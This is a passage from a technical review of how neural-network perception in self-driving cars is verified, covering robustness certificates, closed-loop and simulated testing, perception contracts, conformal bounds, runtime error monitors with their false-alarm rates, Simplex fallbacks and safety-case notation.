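The four certificates for clear conditions are trivial because they compare the clear image with itself. In ten of the other twelve cases, the verifier's result matched the outcome of the drive. The verifier certified none of the five cases in which the car left its lane.

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. In fog, its average deviation was 1.01 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.41, but 0.69 times at full strength. In low sun, it was 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60, but 0.37 times at full strength. The network would have passed in both cases if it had been checked only at full strength.

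Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane. The peaks can't explain it, because the car drove in the fully rendered conditions, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, and not at strengths of 0.41 or 0.60. The drives therefore suggest that the criterion missed two real failures at full strength, and that the verifier rejected these cases for a different reason.

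The averaging may be the cause. If a network's steering is off by 0.05 at ten successive positions and exact at the other 123, the average deviation is 0.0038, well within the tolerance. But the ten positions span 16 seconds, and by the formula above the car would drift 2.8 metres in the first 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a limit on the deviation for the worst single image rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds might avoid both problems.

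The mixed-trained network stayed in its lane on the arterial road in fog and at night, but the verifier certified neither case. Loose bounds were not the cause, because Ghalan and colleagues found ways of varying the strength of the fog or night effect along the road that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The simulator applies one strength to a whole drive, so no simulated drive could have revealed these patterns. Real fog is patchy, but it would rarely vary in the most harmful way at every position.

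Some independent evidence suggests that fog on this road is difficult. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-condition networks and tested them against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. However, the verifier certified the original network for low sun, and in one low-sun drive the car used its entire 0.668-metre margin.

T represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the verdicts match the highway drives partly because T was fitted to them. The arterial road is a fairer test, and the verdicts match the drives there in four of the six informative cases.

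They report that the highway verdicts would be the same for a range of T values that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. The arterial results are more sensitive to T. With T = 1.83, the fog peak at a strength of 0.41 would fall just inside the tolerance. With T = 1.5, the patterns that kept the mixed-trained network from receiving its two certificates would also fall inside, while the low-sun peak would remain outside.

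**Blends and real weather.** A blend of a clear and a foggy image differs from an image of thinner fog. For example, if the fog has a visibility of 100 metres and the blend strength is 0.41, an object 80 metres away looks as it would in real fog with a visibility of about 510 metres. At 20 metres, however, the fog colour makes up 18% of the blend but only 11% of the image in that real fog. Blends of day and night are even less realistic, because they superimpose the headlight beam on a daylit scene. A failure at an intermediate strength is therefore a good reason to render that condition properly and drive in it, which Ghalan and colleagues plan to do.

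## Testing the network inside the driving system

A network's error rate on single images is not enough to work out the risk for the car, because the effect of an error depends on the errors around it. In the derivation by Salay and colleagues, the tracking software loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so a single miss doesn't interrupt the braking. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that occasional misclassifications may not matter in a whole system, because the physical world changes smoothly.

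Other errors add up. Suppose a steering network processes 20 images a second and is wrong by 1 degree on every image, in a car with a 3-metre wheelbase travelling at 30 km/h. If the errors alternate between left and right, the car drifts about 3 centimetres in 2.7 seconds. If they are all to the left, the average error is still 1 degree, but the car drifts about 1.5 metres in the same time, enough to leave an ordinary lane.

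This calculation assumes that the network doesn't react to the drift. A good network steers back when the car is off-centre, but a poor one may steer even worse because its training data contains few views of the road from that position. Engineers need a closed-loop test, in which the network steers the car, to find out which happens.

### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared testing on recorded data with closed-loop testing. They ran three steering networks from the Udacity competition through 90 scenarios each in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the recorded-data test, the network received images from a drive along the correct path and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the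 car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed only on recorded data | Passed only in closed loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Testing on recorded data and testing with the network driving the car gave different results in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 scenarios where the results differed, the network passed the test on recorded data but failed when it drove. In one scenario, the network's steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

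These networks drove poorly overall, failing 83% of the closed-loop tests, which included rain, snow and fog, while the competition's test footage was all sunny. Networks that had passed on recorded data failed the drive 77% of the time, compared with 97% for those that had failed on recorded data. The recorded-data test therefore provides some information, but a pass is weak evidence that a network will drive well.

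The 2.5-degree limit also looks too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a sideways drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That matches a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to the lane, but a constant steering error keeps turning the car. With a 3-metre wheelbase, a 2.5-degree error would move the car 3.7 metres sideways in that time, and a 0.7-degree error would be enough to move it one metre. They report that halving the limit doesn't change their conclusion that recorded-data tests are too optimistic.

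They also looked for conditions in which testing on recorded data is enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. Engineers can use recorded data to reject a bad steering network early, but not to approve a good one. For an object detector, recorded-data tests may instead overstate problems, because they count in full the brief misses that the tracker compensates for.

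### From a scenario to the cause of a failure

A closed-loop test begins with a description of the scenario. One way to describe it is to list attributes of the operational design domain (ODD) and choose a value for each. Ul Haq and colleagues used 32 attributes of the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings, with rules against invalid combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curve. Their 90 scenarios cover every pair of values.

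Such a list is a clumsy way to describe where things are in relation to each other. Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues presented in 2019, is designed for this. An engineer can write that a car stands half a metre from the kerb, turned 10 to 20 degrees towards the road, and the program draws a different scene from these ranges for each run. The engineer can also require that the car be visible to the camera, and the program then discards scenes where it isn't.

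Random scenes rarely cause a failure in a good system, so search tools change the scenarios that seem most likely to cause one and run them again. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's planner assigns every moment to one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light. The researchers found 80 possible transitions between these situations in the code and could test 30 of them. They combined these with 32 types of behaviour by one other vehicle, such as cutting in while braking, to get 712 starting scenarios.

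The tool then varies the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed, runs each variant in a simulator, and keeps the variants with the best scores for the next round. The score is a weighted sum of the run's average distance to the other vehicle, average distance from the lane centre and average angle between the car and the lane. Averages are questionable measures here because one very near miss in a long, otherwise uneventful run barely changes them.

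A run fails if the car hits something, stands still for too long, or neither reaches its destination nor completes an emergency stop. In 20,635 runs the tool found 520 failures, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes, using Apollo's internal messages. At most 113 were collisions. In most of the others, the car got stuck or didn't complete its task. In one case, Apollo didn't change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.8 metres. The researchers patched four of the causes, and the failures they had caused disappeared. The tests included no pedestrians, and the speed limit was only 40 km/h.

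The last step is to decide whether perception or planning was at fault. In two of the failures, Apollo hit a stationary vehicle that its perception software had detected reliably only from about 20 metres. Kim, Han and colleagues calculate that full braking would have stopped the car in 6.5 metres, which implies a speed of about 32 km/h. They attribute the crashes to the planner, which prioritised comfort over hard braking. But at 60 km/h, full braking takes 23 metres, so the same late detection would have made a crash unavoidable.

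Engineers can separate the causes by repeating the run with the simulator's true positions in place of the network's outputs. If the car still crashes, the planner has a fault. If it doesn't, perception errors contributed to the crash, but the planner may have contributed too, as in this example, where the car had enough room to stop. Engineers therefore also need to calculate whether the car could have avoided the crash after the late detection.

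### Whether simulated results carry over to a real car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale model car with a virtual copy on the same 11-metre track. For each of three steering network designs, they trained one version for the real car and one for the virtual car.

On undisturbed laps, the real and simulated cars had statistically indistinguishable steering angles but different positions on the track. The real car took sharper angles and corrected its steering more often, possibly because of noisier images and the delay before its wheels responded. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem accurate.

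The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. This gave 285 pairs of laps. They scored each lap from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for permanently leaving the track in the first sector. The scores matched in 165 pairs (58%). The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the virtual car in 44.

For safety, the laps passed in simulation matter most. The virtual car successfully completed 86 of the disturbed laps, but the real car left the track in 25 of these (29%). Stocco and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty in simulation by how much its steering varied when they randomly switched off parts of it, and found that this helps predict which of these laps fail in reality. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain laps with the real car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures and missed four among the other 44 laps.

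Deliberate attacks on the images had the opposite bias, with the virtual car doing worse than the real one in 16 of 36 pairs of laps and never doing better. Stocco and colleagues conclude that engineers can test such attacks in simulation alone. But they added the attacks digitally to the camera images, so their results don't support that conclusion for attacks with stickers or paint.

Some of the differences may also come from training a separate network for each car, whereas a carmaker would run the same network in both. Tests with a model car travelling at 5 km/h without traffic can't show how well a simulator predicts motorway driving.

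### The same output for a different reason

A simulator can also produce the right result by coincidence. Suppose a network steers by the lane markings in real images and by the skyline in simulated ones. It may choose the same steering angle in both, but the simulated test then gives little evidence about roads where the markings are worn. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking simulations for mechanism parity, which means that the network relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart.

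To measure this, a program searches each image for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. It records how much each part of the image had to change in a grid of 16 by 16 squares, called a decisive map M. The result is the average squared difference between the two maps:

distance = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

A distance of zero means the maps are identical. A second version averages each map by type of object, which can show, for example, that poles influence the network less in synthetic images.

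Safaei and colleagues used 96 real street images, ten image generators and three networks, which find the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane markings. The distance between the evidence behind the outputs hardly fell as the outputs became more similar, though it should have fallen sharply if matching outputs implied matching evidence. The correlations were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane markings.

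In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and matching output but also had a large distance between the maps. This is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected by chance. The ranking is also relative, so an image could rank high even if the outputs didn't match well. The drivable areas in the real and synthetic images had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.45.

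An experiment with a known answer better supports the measure. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. They then set the patch to show the original network's output. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, but the distance was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and its map highlighted the patch.

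A similar experiment did not work for the other two networks. When Safaei and colleagues calculated the maps with a different method, the distances for steering and lane markings were almost unrelated to the first set (correlations of 0.13 and 0.11). The measure is therefore too unreliable to rank simulators. It also does not directly measure failures, since the study compared single images and not drives. The researchers recommend using it to pick out suspicious cases for people to examine, and warn that a small distance is not evidence of safety.

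### Perception contracts

Simulation tests one drive at a time. To cover all drives, engineers can use a perception contract, which is a stated bound on the perception error. They first prove that the controller keeps the car safe under any error within the bound, then check on data whether the network's error stays within it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls the first step correctness and the second conformance.

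As an example, take a car that must stay within 0.6 metres of the lane centre. At each step, the controller corrects half the offset it perceives. If the true offset is y and the perception error is e, the next offset is

y_next = y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2

If the current offset y and the error e are both within 0.6 metres in either direction, the next offset will be too. The contract is therefore that the error never exceeds 0.6 metres, and the proof covers every possible sequence of such errors.

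A constant error of 0.7 metres breaks the contract. Starting from the centre, the car is 0.35, 0.53 and then 0.61 metres off, so it leaves the permitted strip at the third step. A single error of 0.7 metres from the same position would be harmless, because the car would move 0.35 metres and then return. The contract forbids both, so a network can fail it even if its rare, brief errors would never cause an accident.

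Hsieh and colleagues applied this approach to LaneNet, a lane-detection network, in a simulated electric vehicle. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they estimated LaneNet's typical bias and calculated how far its output could vary around that bias before the controller made a dangerous correction. They then used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to prove that the controller meets its requirement for all outputs within these limits.

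On test images, LaneNet stayed within the limits more than 90% of the time in several cells, but rarely did so near the lane centre, because Hsieh and colleagues required the car's tracking error never to grow. In the example above, e couldn't exceed y, which would leave no room for error when the car is exactly in the centre. A well-driven car spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof is missing where the car would need it most often, though Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap unimportant because the car is already well placed there. Requiring the car to stay within a fixed strip instead might avoid the problem.

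Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the 90% as a probability of safety. They sampled positions and lighting conditions evenly, but a real car encounters some far more often than others. At ten frames a second, 90% would also mean that about one frame every second violates the contract.

Contracts can also help while the car drives. The method of Miao and colleagues works out which true situations could have produced the network's output, then acts on the most dangerous one. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely without it, the method kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the network broke its contract. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a similar idea for aircraft on taxiways, permitting an action only if it is allowed in every situation consistent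 with the perception output.

### Where the guarantee becomes statistical

The proof about the controller is exact, but the check on the network is statistical, because no finite set of images can show that its error never exceeds the bound. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculate a probability for the combination. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

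1. Record N drives and note the largest perception error in each.
2. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. Here α is the accepted probability that a new drive exceeds it.
4. Calculate every state the car could reach if its perception errors stay within the bound, and check that none is unsafe.

With 999 drives and an α of 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error. If the last step succeeds, a new drive is safe with a probability of at least 99%. The method counts whole drives, so errors in successive frames don't have to be independent. Bounding each frame separately and adding up the risks would require at least 19,999 recorded drives for a drive of 200 frames, compared with 99 when counting whole drives.

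A single bound on perception error for the whole drive can be too loose to prove anything, because perception is often much worse in some situations, such as at high speed, when images blur. Geng and colleagues divide the car's possible states into regions, each with its own bound and a share of α. If α is 1% and is split equally among five regions, at least 499 drives must pass through each region. In trials that included a one-tenth-scale racing car, the regional bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that vary only with time.

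Even with a probability of 99% per drive, the errors could exceed the bound in one drive out of 100. If each drive lasts 20 seconds, that is about once every 33 minutes, although not every such error would cause an accident. To reduce this to one drive in a million, engineers would have to record at least 999,999 drives.

The probability also applies only to new drives with the same controller and the same mix of starting positions and conditions. A new controller takes the car to different positions, where the network receives different images, so engineers have to record the drives again. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such conditions, including sensor quality and delays, into the contract and having the network output "unknown" when the conditions don't hold. If the recorded drives come from a simulator, the 99% applies to simulated drives, and engineers still need real drives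 to check whether the bound holds on the road.

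## Monitoring the network on the road

A guarantee based on recorded drives holds only for new drives under the same conditions, and a car in service will eventually encounter different conditions. While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks whether the network's current output can be trusted.

A monitor on the road has no labels to compare the network's outputs with, as a program can in a test, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four: the output conflicts with data from another sensor, it breaks a physical law, it doesn't fit earlier frames, or the network's neurons behave unusually.

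Images can differ from the training data for many reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention worn camera mountings that vibrate, heavier rain than the designers expected, and scenes that were too dangerous to record for training. They also point out that staying within the operational design domain (ODD) isn't enough. In a car built for Europe, the network may not have learned a rare European traffic sign from a handful of training images, even though that sign, unlike a Chinese one, is inside the ODD.

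### Activation patterns

The monitor in nn-dependability-kit comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. It checks whether the network reached its decision in a way that also occurred in training:

1. After training, engineers choose a layer of ReLU neurons close to the output and run all the training images through the network again.
2. For each correctly classified image, a program writes down a 1 for every neuron with an output above zero and a 0 for every other neuron.
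3. It stores these patterns separately for each class.
4. It adds all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.
5. In the car, the monitor looks up each new pattern in the set for the class that the network chose, and raises an alarm if the pattern isn't there.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, the stored patterns for "stop sign" are 1100 and 1110, and the allowed distance is 1. The pattern 0110 differs from 1110 only in the first position, so it passes. The pattern 0011 differs from 1110 in three positions and from 1100 in all four, so the monitor raises an alarm.

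The choice of allowed distance matters because a larger distance makes the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. The set contains 8 of the 16 possible patterns at distance 1 and 14 at distance 2. At distance 3 it contains all 16, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues choose the distance using labelled validation images, enlarging the set until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error.

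A binary decision diagram stores each set as a series of yes-or-no checks on single neurons. The diagram for the set containing 1100 and 1110 checks whether neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on and neuron 4 is off. It skips neuron 3, which can be either on or off. A lookup takes at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons with the most influence on the class.

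Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. For the signs, they built it only for the stop-sign class and used a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. They report percentages, so the counts below assume 10,000 digits, the size of the standard test set, and 240 sign images, the smallest number that fits the published figures.

| Test | Allowed distance | Alarms | Alarms that met a real error |
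|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 (7.66%) | 82 (10.7%) |
| Digits | 1 | 201 (2.01%) | 44 (21.9%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 (32.9%) | 8 (10.1%) |
| Stop sign | 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 (19.4%) |
| Stop sign | 2 | 17 (7.1%) | 7 (41.2%) |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 (4.6%) | 6 (54.5%) |

The network misread 119 of the digits. At distance 2, the monitor raises few alarms and almost a third of them are justified, but it catches only 16% of the errors, compared with 69% at distance 0. The stop-sign results look better, because the monitor raises 68 fewer alarms at distance 3 than at distance 0 and misses only two more errors. But only eleven alarms remain at distance 3, six of them justified, so the true share of justified alarms could be from about 23% to 83%.

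An alarm means that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. The absence of an alarm proves much less, because images with the same on-off pattern can still lie on different sides of the border between two classes. A rise in alarms can also show engineers that conditions have changed and that the network may need retraining.

### Ranges and distances

On-off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron responds. A range monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside the range seen in training by more than a small margin. The assume-guarantee proof for Audi's network relies on this kind of monitor.

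Ranges for single neurons miss unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are unremarkable separately but very strange together. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of neuron values, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is their covariance matrix. D is 1.5 for the values 1.5 and 1.5, and 6.7 for the values 1.5 and −1.5.

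Another solution is to cluster the training data and draw a separate box of ranges around each cluster. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls in, and defines a version that tolerates small disturbances.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations from the mean can be misleading, because this rule of thumb assumes that a neuron's values follow a bell curve. If they do, 99.7% of them lie within those limits. Cheng and colleagues warn against this assumption in their 2023 tutorial and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at least 88.9% of the values lie within three standard deviations, and guaranteeing 99.7% would require limits about 18 standard deviations from the mean.

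### Confidence and ensembles

The simplest monitor uses the confidence that the network already provides. But networks can assign very high confidence to images unlike anything in their training data. In the tutorial, a network trained on handwritten digits classified about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing as digits with a confidence above 95%.

Dividing the network's scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities reduces this overconfidence. With three classes and scores of 4, 0 and 0, setting T = 3 lowers the top confidence from 96% to 65%. In the clothing example, T = 3 and a cut-off of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing and kept most of the digits. The paper acknowledges that one set of strange images is not enough to validate a monitor.

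For a detector, the larger problem is that a missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no confidence score.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, and the amount they disagree is a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which Stocco and colleagues used with their model car, gets a similar measure by running one network repeatedly. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* that both methods take a lot of computation for a detector that has to work in real time. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of a single network on every frame. Ensembles also can't reveal errors that all their members share, and the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that such errors are common.

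Ries and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, in which a single network learns to output an expected error with each box coordinate. These estimates are usually inaccurate until someone calibrates them on labelled data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns such estimates into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Geng and colleagues use it to bound the perception error over a whole drive. Ries and colleagues apply the method to each edge of a bounding box. They rank the network's errors on labelled objects it didn't train on, and use the ranking to set a margin around the predicted edge. α is the accepted probability that the true edge lies outside this margin.

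A box has four edges, so being 90% sure of the whole box requires an α of 2.5% for each edge, a quarter of the permitted 10% failure rate. With 999 labelled objects, the margin is the 975th smallest error. If that is 12 pixels, every predicted edge gets that margin in both directions, whether the object is a clear car nearby or a blurred one far away. Dividing each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty before sorting makes the margin narrower for easy objects and wider for hard ones. On three driving data sets, this raised the intersection over union (IoU) by up to 19%.

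These margins apply only to objects that the network detects. To limit misses, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* calibrates the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a box. It uses the highest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed in n labelled images. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, R may be at most 19.2%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new images come from the same mix of conditions as the labelled ones. Weather and darkness break this assumption. In BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, a detector whose threshold was calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each night condition brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false boxes per image,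 or at least 430 a second at ten frames a second.

The car also needs to know which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators in the study could not reliably identify fog. The paper therefore proposes estimating the probability that each box is real and keeping the box if this is at least 1/(1 + λ). The engineer chooses λ, the number of false boxes to accept for each avoided miss. If λ is 9, the detector keeps every box that is at least 10% likely to be real. This makes the trade-off between misses and false boxes explicit but gives up the guarantee, which the authors plan to restore by calibrating λ itself.

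### Checks over time and between sensors

Some monitors check whether the network's outputs make sense, without examining its neurons. A car 40 metres ahead can't vanish within a tenth of a second, so if its bounding box does, that suggests an error. PerceMon, one of the tools in the 2023 tutorial, checks such rules on the stream of boxes, but slows down rapidly as the number of objects grows. Another method records where objects of each class and size appear in the training images, and raises an alarm when a detected object is somewhere unexpected, such as a pedestrian in the sky.

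Rules about changes over time can detect a lost object or a label that flips between "car" and "truck", but not a pedestrian whom the network has missed in every frame.

Adding a second type of sensor costs money but can reveal errors by the camera network. Lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses and doesn't need daylight, so it may detect a pedestrian the camera network misses at night. As with two networks, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, and if every disagreement raises an alarm, false detections by either sensor will cause false alarms.

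### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Monitors that use activation patterns, ranges or distances detect unfamiliar inputs, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. But the network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it makes many errors on familiar inputs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give an example with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their network correctly classifies 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of moderately brightened copies. With 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector that rejects every brightened image and accepts every original would reject 804 images that the network classifies correctly and accept 63 that it gets wrong. The detector would catch only 196 of the network's 259 errors, or 76%.

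The problem remains even when the unfamiliar images show classes the network doesn't know, so rejecting them is always justified. In the median experiment of this kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar images. The method that is best at spotting unfamiliar images isn't always best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

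Another recommendation is to leave misclassified training images out when building a monitor. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers that widen the range of values the monitor accepts. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that a range monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Another approach is to train the monitor on examples of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and train the monitor to predict whether the detector has missed a person. On its own, the detector found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs. The researchers then had the monitor reject images, using a threshold that wrongly rejects about 5% of those in which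 the detector finds everyone. In the accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of the people. With three out-of-distribution detectors in place of this monitor, the figure was about 65%.

The 84.5% figure excludes everyone in the rejected images, whom a car would still have to avoid hitting. The advantage was also smaller on images with rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 67% to 68% for the three alternatives.

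### Results on driving data

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) also train their monitor on failures. The monitor summarises the activity in two early parts of a lidar detector over four successive frames and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed a road user in this corridor in 918 (15%) of the 6,019 test frames from nuScenes. The last column is calculated from these counts.

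| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among the other frames | Alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, the probability of a miss is 18% in frames that trigger an alarm, only slightly higher than the 15% across all frames. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one high score more likely. Yatbaz and colleagues regard their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

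In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) report what look like much better results for camera detectors. Their monitor combines features from four layers of the detector. With the Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, it flagged all but 3.1% of the frames in which the detector had missed an object.

However, the false-alarm rate must have been high. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame without one, was 0.716. A monitor that flags 96.9% of the frames with a miss and a share f of the others has an AUROC of at least 0.969 × (1 − f), so f was at least 26%. It would be that low only if the monitor ranked every pair of frames wrongly except those in which it flagged only the frame with the miss. If it also correctly ranked half of the pairs in which it flagged both frames or neither, f would be 54%.

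A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer missed errors either. With another detector, DETR, on the KITTI driving data, Keser and Knoll's monitor had an AUROC of 0.912 and failed to flag 21% of the frames with a miss. A monitor that used only the last layer had a lower AUROC, 0.891, but left only 6% of them unflagged. The thresholds differed in strictness, so a fair comparison has to use the same false-alarm rate for both monitors.

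### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would be far better than any of these results, but at 30 frames a second it would still mean 1,080 false alarms an hour. If the network errs in one frame out of 1,000 and the monitor catches 80% of these errors, it also raises about 86 justified alarms an hour, so 93% of all alarms are false. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about one in 108 million frames.

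The monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. If false alarms in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur about once every nine hours, and waiting for them would take less than a tenth of a second. But a wet lens or a low sun affects many successive frames, so false alarms can come in bursts. If each burst lasts 30 frames, there are still 36 bursts an hour, and waiting for three alarms removes none of them. To ignore them, the monitor would have to wait more than a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres.

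Engineers should count false alarms per hour of driving and measure how long they last. They should also measure how long the monitor takes to react to a real error, because a correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late for the car to stop.

### What the car does after an alarm

When the monitor detects a problem, the car can hand over to a human driver, slow down, or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as stopping at the roadside. Stopping has its own risks, such as a rear-end crash. A brief doubt about one bounding box may need only a milder response, such as assuming the most dangerous situation that fits the network's output, as Miao and colleagues do.

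Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Perception Simplex applies this idea to obstacle detection. A lidar program that uses no neural network looks for obstacles that the main software has missed, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop.

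Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to avoid unnecessary stops:

1. The main software proposes an action.
2. The safety layer checks it against constraints, such as keeping clear of an obstacle. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
3. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the violated constraints back, and the main software calculates a new action.
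4. If the new action also fails, the safety layer carries out its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always meets the constraints. The proof is short because the car carries out only actions that have passed the check or come from the safety layer. It assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, and that the car starts in a state where a safe action exists and always leads to another such state.

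These assumptions limit how the car can drive. The lidar program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if its height is at least k × distance + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the program would be guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.4 metres high only within 20 metres. Even with no reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 56 km/h or less.

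The safety layer also uses lane boundaries from a neural network, although safety standards normally forbid such a layer from relying on outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the lane detector and the main obstacle detector don't use each other's results, so an error in one can't spread to the other. But both can depend on the same sensors, so a dirty lens could affect both. If a wrong lane boundary makes an obstacle in the car's path appear to be outside it, the safety layer may ignore the obstacle.

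This design guards against undetected obstacles but not missed stop signs. The lidar program doesn't classify what it detects, so it can't tell a stop sign from any other roadside post. A more suitable fallback for the stop-sign detector would be a map of the junctions with stop signs, so that the car slows down for them even when the network misses the sign.

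## Building the safety argument from the evidence

Data checks, image tests, proofs, simulated drives and runtime monitors produce different kinds of evidence, and none of them alone shows that a car is safe. A safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance argument, organizes this evidence to support the claim that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A diagram starts with a claim at the top and ends with evidence at the bottom, using these elements:

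- goal: a claim, such as "the network detects stop signs in fog"
- strategy: the way the argument splits a goal into smaller ones
- solution: a piece of evidence, such as a test report
- context: information that limits a claim, such as the operational design domain (ODD)
- assumption: a statement that the argument relies on without proving it
- justification: the reason for a choice, such as using tests instead of proofs

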